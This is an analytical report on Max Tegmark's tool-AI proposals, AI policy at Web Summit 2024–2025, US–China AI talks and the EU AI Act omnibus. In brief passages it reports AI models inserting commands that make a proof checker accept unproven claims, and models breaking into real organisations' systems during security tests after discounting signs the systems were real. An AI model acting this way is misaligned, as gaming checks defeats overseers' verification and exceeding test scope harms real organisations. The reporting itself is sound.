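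Unlike tests, a proof covers every pair of numbers. Suppose the program adds place by place and carries, as taught in school. At each place it adds the binary digits *a* and *b* and the incoming carry *c*, writes down a digit *s* and passes on a new carry *d*, so that *a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*d*. If the remaining digits have values *x* and *y*, and the program adds those shorter lists correctly, the whole answer is *s* + 2(*x* + *y* + *d*). This equals (*a* + 2*x*) + (*b* + 2*y*) + *c*, the two original numbers plus the carry. So if the program is right for lists of one length, it is right for lists one digit longer, and therefore for every length. The proof would fail if the AI had hidden an error that affected even one pair of numbers.

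However, this specification would also accept a program that puts a million useless zeros after every answer, because zeros in the highest places do not change a number's value. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other programming languages. They also had to screen for cheating, such as inserting a command that makes the checker accept a claim without proof.

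The problem is much harder outside mathematics. Unlike addition, "a drug that does not harm patients" has no exact definition, and a proof about a drug would also need an accurate mathematical model of the human body. The LessWrong reader who raised the fear of authoritarianism made a similar objection. He thought proofs could make software much more secure but could not show that a gene or virus was harmless. He mentioned a bet between two researchers, due to be settled in 2027, on whether anyone can use formal proof to design three locks that nobody can open illegitimately.

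A proof also covers only the program, not the AI that wrote it, so somebody still has to keep that AI from acting on its own while it works. If writing the most useful tools requires the abilities of an AGI, the proposal depends on the machine that Tegmark wants to prohibit.

### "The 95% AI" in 2025

Tegmark returned in November 2025 with a more specific account of tool AI. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, he distinguished between domain intelligence (skill at a particular kind of task), generality (the ability to do a wide range of tasks) and autonomy (the ability to act without supervision). Tools have one or two of these properties. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly skilled but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is skilled and autonomous, but it only drives. Tegmark was concerned about AI with all three properties, which could replace people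 entirely.

According to the summary, AI now succeeds 96% of the time at "VeriCoding", which means writing both a program and its proof. In the benchmark paper, that figure is for the easier task of proving an existing program correct, and it is the share of problems solved by at least one of the models tested.

| Task | Best single model | At least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Prove an existing program correct, in Dafny | 89% | 96% |
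| Write a program and prove it correct, in Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| The same, in Verus | 31% | 44% |
| The same, in Lean | 18% | 27% |

Dafny, Verus and Lean are systems for writing programs whose correctness a computer can check. Most of the problems needed fewer than 100 lines of code. The success rate for vericoding at the time was not 96%, and it is unclear whether Tegmark or the summarising software mixed up the tasks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

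The "95%" in the title also shows less than it seems to. According to the summary, 95% of Americans prefer AI tools to a superintelligence that could make humanity obsolete. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The figure comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. According to the pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that covered its possible benefits and warned of "extreme risks", then chose how they thought companies should develop it. Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible", according to the institute's account, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

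Not all of the other 95% opposed building superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% would wait until developers had shown that it was safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as ambiguous and 16% as in favour, which includes the 5%. So about 11% of Americans were content for companies to build it through normal business processes, yet Tegmark's 95% includes them. A majority of 64% still favoured waiting or never building it. Transformer discloses that the institute gives money to its publisher.

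### A call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released the survey alongside its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

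The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Tegmark as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which is closer to the survey question. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, as saying that the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" because it only requires adequate safety measures first.

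The statement is narrower than the position Tegmark took in Lisbon in 2024, because it would allow AI that equals people but does not surpass them, which he had wanted to stop. This may have helped to attract such varied signatories. The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, how to measure public support or how to enforce the prohibition. A later poll of Americans in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which used almost the same wording for the statement's conditions, found 69% in favour of the prohibition and 9% against.

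### Do useful tools become agents?

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tool AI may not stay a tool. An AI that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act, so a company that lets its AI act will be faster and cheaper. An AI that can choose which information to look for and which experiments to run will also learn more. Competition therefore favours autonomous AI, even if nobody sets out to build it.

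When a LessWrong reader raised the problem in 2024, Tegmark replied that he had defined tool AI as controllable. An AI without a numerical guarantee of control would fail the safety standard, he said, and the law would prohibit its release. The reader answered that this made "tool AI" a new name for safe AI and didn't explain how to build it. Another reader warned that even a harmless assistant could write the code for a dangerous system if someone asked. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would probably ban "fully unrestricted superassistants" and allow more limited ones.

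The three properties of 2025 partly answer the complaint about the name, because one can check whether an AI is general or autonomous without knowing whether it is safe. AI agents now on the market, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, combine all three properties to a considerable degree. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

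Control of AI has not kept up with its capabilities. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted the signs that the systems were real.

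This evidence supports both Branwen's prediction and Tegmark's worry. It also means Tegmark's policy would require people to give up more. In 2024 he could present it as giving up a machine that did not exist, but applied strictly today, his standard would take away products that many businesses already use.

### Trump's return and Elon Musk

Trump had won the presidential election six days before Web Summit 2024 opened. In the session "A New Trump Era", on 12 November, Katherine Maher, who had left Web Summit to run the American broadcaster NPR, moderated a discussion between the actor Richard Schiff and the activist and podcaster DeRay Mckesson. None of the three was an AI specialist. According to Nextgov's *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation*, Schiff compared the technology industry to the oil industry, saying it had enough money to shape policy. He called Elon Musk the "shadow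 vice president" and predicted that the industry would get whatever it wanted, with no new regulation or action against monopolies. Mckesson criticised Musk for making X more ideological.

Tegmark was more hopeful about Musk. In another session, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Tegmark whether Musk's fears about AI might influence Trump, and he said "I hope so". He had some grounds for hope, since Musk had supported a Californian AI safety bill that OpenAI and Google opposed. Tegmark hoped Musk would persuade Trump that it was against America's interests for its companies to build something "that we lose control over in two years". Two years have passed without humanity losing control of AI in the sense he meant.

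There is little sign that Musk had the effect Tegmark hoped for, and Schiff's forecast was much more accurate over the first year and a half. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, though Tegmark had told Davies that the order was "quite weak". Musk spent his months in government cutting staff and spending, left in May 2025 and quarrelled publicly with Trump soon afterwards. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

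It looks less good now. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July. Lawfare calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The industry did not get everything it wanted, but nothing suggests that Musk was the reason.

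### Washington, Beijing and the missing treaty

On the opening night, Tegmark had predicted that America and China would each adopt safety standards for their own reasons, as they had for medicines and aircraft. They would then discuss how to stop countries such as North Korea from building AGI. Finally, they would press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium treaty lasting until someone solved the problem of control. He argued that China's government likes its power too much to let a company build something that could take it away.

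The standards are incomplete. Since 2023 China has required companies to assess and register many public chatbots, but largely to control the chatbots' output. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). America's framework is voluntary on paper. Neither country has anything like the numerical test Tegmark wants for AGI.

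When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The dialogue's name is also misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. On 11 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

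None of these accounts mentions a moratorium. Tegmark's colleague Anthony Aguirre was already asking for more before the summit's results came out. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls by leaders at the United Nations to slow the race but said the situation required "practical solutions".

Tegmark's view of the Chinese government has held up better than his timetable. Xi said at the Trump-Xi summit that AI must remain "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But a diplomatic speech is weak evidence of what China would do if it were about to take the lead. Trump said the same month that "whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is very difficult for them to act together because they believe in AI's competitive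 value.

Amodei, whose strategy Tegmark had attacked in 2024, announced a precautionary slowdown that September. He also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

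## The 2024 and 2025 debates on how strictly Europe should regulate AI

Tegmark was arguing about AI that nobody had built yet. The EU's AI Act, which covers AI already on sale, entered into force on 1 August 2024, three months before that year's Web Summit, but most of its requirements were to start later. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the rest, including the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and exam marking, was due in August 2026. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, had until August 2027. So when speakers in Lisbon discussed the burden of the Act, they mostly meant one that companies expected to face later.

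### What the companies wanted

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, spoke on 12 November 2024, the same day as Tegmark's talk. SiliconANGLE's *At Web Summit, cloud and chip providers maneuver for market share* (2024) quotes him saying that "part of our work as a community" was to "build out an AI governance machine". He also wanted an industrial revolution that was "sensitive to the needs of the planet". He did not specify in either remark which rules he would accept.

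Smith had been a little more specific in June 2023, when he said that AI was not an existential risk but did need human oversight, and that countries should coordinate their rules (Pitchers, 2023, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*). So he disagreed with Tegmark about the danger but agreed that rules were necessary. Supporting governance also costs Microsoft less than it would cost a start-up, because Microsoft can afford the kind of high upfront costs that McAfee had warned would favour companies able to pay them.

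Michael O'Flaherty, human rights commissioner of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), argued for acting early. He said AI needed guardrails and the point was "prevention, not chasing after everything that went wrong". This is upstream governance in McAfee's sense, though O'Flaherty was defending people's dignity rather than proposing a procedure for approving models.

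Smith returned in 2025 and told *Fortune* that Microsoft had more demand for AI than it could supply and that the industry had "years, if not decades" of growth ahead (Edwards, 2025, *AI won't become a bubble*). His remarks do not suggest that European rules were holding Microsoft back, although the company sells worldwide and smaller firms may have a harder time.

Rev Lebaredian, an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, was more critical, but of American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. He said that if America tried to exclude the Chinese, they would "find a way to go develop the same things", according to AFP's *US-China tensions weigh on Lisbon's Web Summit* (2025). Nvidia would benefit from lifting the restrictions because it would sell more chips.

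### Virkkunen in Lisbon, eight days before the omnibus

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, spoke on Centre Stage on the afternoon of 11 November 2025. *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen discusses EU support for tech industry at Web Summit* (2025), a Commission notice from the day before, listed her subjects as investment in start-ups, AI and supercomputers, and how EU policies could "simplify growth". AFP's report of her remarks is mostly about technological sovereignty, the ability to obtain critical technologies without relying on a foreign supplier. She told the audience it was "important that we are not dependent on one country or one company", pointed to 8,000 European start-ups working on AI, and called for a rule that public bodies should buy European.

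Microsoft illustrated the problem that day by announcing a $10 billion AI data centre in Portugal with the British company Nscale, which would give Europe more computing power but through an American company. Virkkunen's answer, a preference for European suppliers, is also hard to reconcile with simplification because it gives public buyers one more condition to check. Portugal's government told another audience at the event that it wanted to simplify its procurement law.

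The Commission was already considering changes to the AI Act. On 7 November its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was reflecting on concerns raised by companies and member states. Asked about pressure from the Trump administration, he replied that "we are fully behind the AI Act". Supporting the law was compatible with giving companies more time to prepare for it. AFP's *EU eyes tweaks to AI law to heed tech industry 'concerns'* (2025) mentions longer deadlines as one possibility, and adds that Virkkunen had suggested easier compliance earlier in the year. On 19 November the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay the high-risk rules.

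### Privacy law got there first

European regulators could already apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to AI before the AI Act. The GDPR is the EU's privacy law, and since 2018 it has applied to anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including companies that train AI on it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces it against many of the largest American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In Lisbon in 2025, Des Hogan, one of its commissioners, explained the commission's record on AI. The details below come from Web Summit's *Regulating at the speed of innovation*, another of the organisers' AI-generated summaries, and are only as reliable as that summary.

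Hogan described three cases. The commission suggested improvements to Google's chatbot Bard before Google launched it in Europe. It asked Meta to pause a plan to train AI on personal data, and Meta disagreed but complied. It took X to court for similar reasons.

None of this required a law about AI, and in the first two cases the regulator acted before the release or the training. The timing matters because personal data are hard to remove from a trained model, as Chelsea Manning pointed out in 2023. The regulator delayed Meta's project and obtained better terms, but Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after offering them a way to object. That is about what one can expect from privacy law, which governs how companies use data and does little about a model that is dangerous for other reasons.

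The Irish commission also asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for a common opinion. Hogan said companies may develop AI if they have a legal basis for using the data, are open about it and use no more than they need. He recommended making data anonymous, or at least replacing names with codes. He considered the GDPR friendly to innovation because it does not favour or forbid any technology. A start-up might answer that the limit on data use is hard to apply to language models, which generally improve with more text.

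Hogan also had to answer a question about independence, because Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Meta, had just become a fellow commissioner. Hogan said that Sweeney had also worked in journalism and as a government adviser, and that she would follow standard practice by taking no part in decisions about Meta or the payments company Stripe "for relevant periods". This deals with individual cases but does less about general questions, such as what counts as a legal basis for training AI, which affect Meta as much as anyone even when no case involving it is open.

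### Are rules the obstacle?

The 2025 panel "Simplifying to scale" addressed the main disagreement, which is whether European companies are held back by rules or by a lack of capital or a divided market. Europe should cut the rules if they are the obstacle, but otherwise cutting the AI Act would give up protection for very little growth. The source is again an AI-generated summary, Web Summit's *Simplifying to scale*.

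João Cotrim de Figueiredo, a Portuguese member of the European Parliament, blamed Europe's rules for its economic lag. He argued that Europe had succeeded in emergencies such as the pandemic by getting round them, and that it should treat the lag as another emergency. He had little faith in new simplification packages, because by his count the EU had acted on only 10.8% of the recommendations in a competitiveness report by Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank president. He also presented "The Simplometer", an AI app that looks for complicated wording in EU laws, suggests simpler versions and could rank politicians by how much they simplify.

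The example of the pandemic is weaker than it sounds, because it supports faster procedures but leaves open whether the requirements themselves should be dropped. Regulators sped up vaccine approval partly by reviewing data as they arrived, but companies still had to run large trials.

Simone Skovshoved, of the lobby group Danish Entrepreneurs, put more weight on money and fragmentation. She said Europe was short of €800 billion of capital a year and that 30% of its unicorns (private start-ups worth over $1 billion) had moved abroad. Both figures seem to come from Draghi's 2024 report. Draghi's €750–800 billion was the extra investment Europe needed for everything from clean energy to defence, so it does not measure what start-ups lack. The unicorns were founded between 2008 and 2021, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the Act cannot explain why they left.

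Monika Liikamaa, who runs the Finnish payments company Enfuce, complained that European investors wanted quick profits while American ones backed long-term growth. She also pointed out that European pension funds are often not allowed to invest in risky young companies. This makes the choice between rules and capital less clear-cut, because rules cause some of the shortage of capital, though these rules concern pensions rather than AI. Most of the panel's other complaints were about company law, licensing and procurement. Its most concrete proposal was a "28th regime", a single European legal form that a start-up could use instead of dealing with 27 national systems. A later deadline in the AI Act would not spare investors from having to learn 27 sets of company law.

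"Who honestly believes regulation is what is truly holding back AI in Europe?" Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the omnibus, asked at a conference in Dublin in June 2026. He blamed a lack of "compute, capital and energy" instead, according to Bracy (2026), in *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*. Europe has about 5% of the world's computing capacity, its venture capital is smaller and more divided than America's, and it lacks the power supply for the data centres that the most advanced models need. Hours after he spoke, the Commission proposed laws on chips and cloud computing, aiming to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

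McNamara is right about the largest obstacles, at least for companies that want to train leading models, because an exemption from the AI Act would not give them the electricity they need. His argument is weaker for a small company that sells software for sorting job applications. Such a company needs little computing power, and the cost of documenting and testing its product could be a significant part of its budget. Nobody could measure that cost in 2025 because the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

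### What the omnibus changed

Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the national governments, approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The table shows the main dates.

| Requirement | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
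|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency rules, such as disclosing chatbots | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of real people without consent, or of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |
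| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and the standards turn them into specific steps. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the rest were still in preparation. The late standards were a real problem for companies, and may be again in December 2027 if the standards bodies do not speed up.

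The delay could also permanently exempt more systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the omnibus, the high-risk rules do not apply to systems put on the market before the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The original Act had the same exemption with an earlier cut-off. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 may never have to meet the requirements if it makes no significant design changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

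Some requirements became lighter. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to help them learn about it. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act, but the Commission must write matching requirements into the separate machinery law. Medium-sized companies get some of the concessions that small ones already had, including simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

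Parliament and the Council refused to loosen the rules as much as the Commission had proposed. Suppliers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the 2023 exemption from the high-risk rules, and the Commission wanted to stop requiring suppliers to register when they claim it. The final deal restored the requirement, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Without the register, outsiders would have struggled to find out who had claimed the exemption.

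The new ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on X, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It covers realistic images, video and audio. A supplier may not sell a system designed to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. An organisation that uses AI breaks the ban only if it intends to make the material. If people get round the safeguards, the supplier must take corrective steps that are reasonable given, in part, how it released the system. The law gives open-source release as an example, which is sensible but doesn't solve the old problem of downloaded copies.

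The omnibus also extends the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to many applications that a company builds on its own model and to AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The list of high-risk uses is otherwise intact and still covers the assessment of students, an inclusion McAfee had objected to in 2021.

### Pause, rescue or missed opportunity

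Even the omnibus's supporters describe it differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who steered it through Parliament with McNamara, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". McNamara said that it preserved the Act's structure and gave companies legal certainty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes both. McNamara's description is closer to the text, since most of the Act is already in force or has a fixed date.

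Support in Parliament had fallen by the final vote. In March 2026 members backed Parliament's own version of the law by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law passed by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the EU regulates AI too heavily and that the omnibus left the problem in place. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give the EU more time. The law firm White & Case, which advises companies on the Act, agrees that the extension does not materially reduce the work companies must do. In November 2025, digital rights groups had attacked the Commission's wider package for the opposite reason, saying it weakened protections Europeans already had. That package would also amend the GDPR, and negotiations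 on those changes continue.

Raposo's criticism is fair if the requirements themselves are excessive, but the omnibus cannot settle whether they are, and no one will know until companies have tried to meet them. Waiting leaves other people less protected. Someone whom a biased hiring program rejects in 2027 will still have discrimination and privacy law to rely on, but the program's maker will not yet have had to test it for bias under the AI Act.

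### Does the Act cover AI agents?

The AI Act, which Europe has delayed, dates from before AI agents became common. At Web Summit's sister event in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026, Virkkunen said the Act needed no update for them. She argued that it is technology-neutral and that its provisions on generative AI and reducing risks already apply, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

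As the law is written, she is largely right. An agent that sorts job applications is high-risk for the same reason as any other program that sorts them, and the makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not the model acts on its own. The omnibus even includes "Agentic AI" in its list of codes for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems, among emerging technologies that no other code covers.

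The high-risk category is hard to apply to general agents because it depends on a system's intended use, and a general agent is intended for almost anything. If an employer uses an agent to choose staff and its maker has not marketed it for hiring, the Act treats the employer as the supplier, who must test and document the system. A small firm would struggle to do that for an agent whose training it knows nothing about. Jascha Bareis raised the same objection during the deadlock of 2023.
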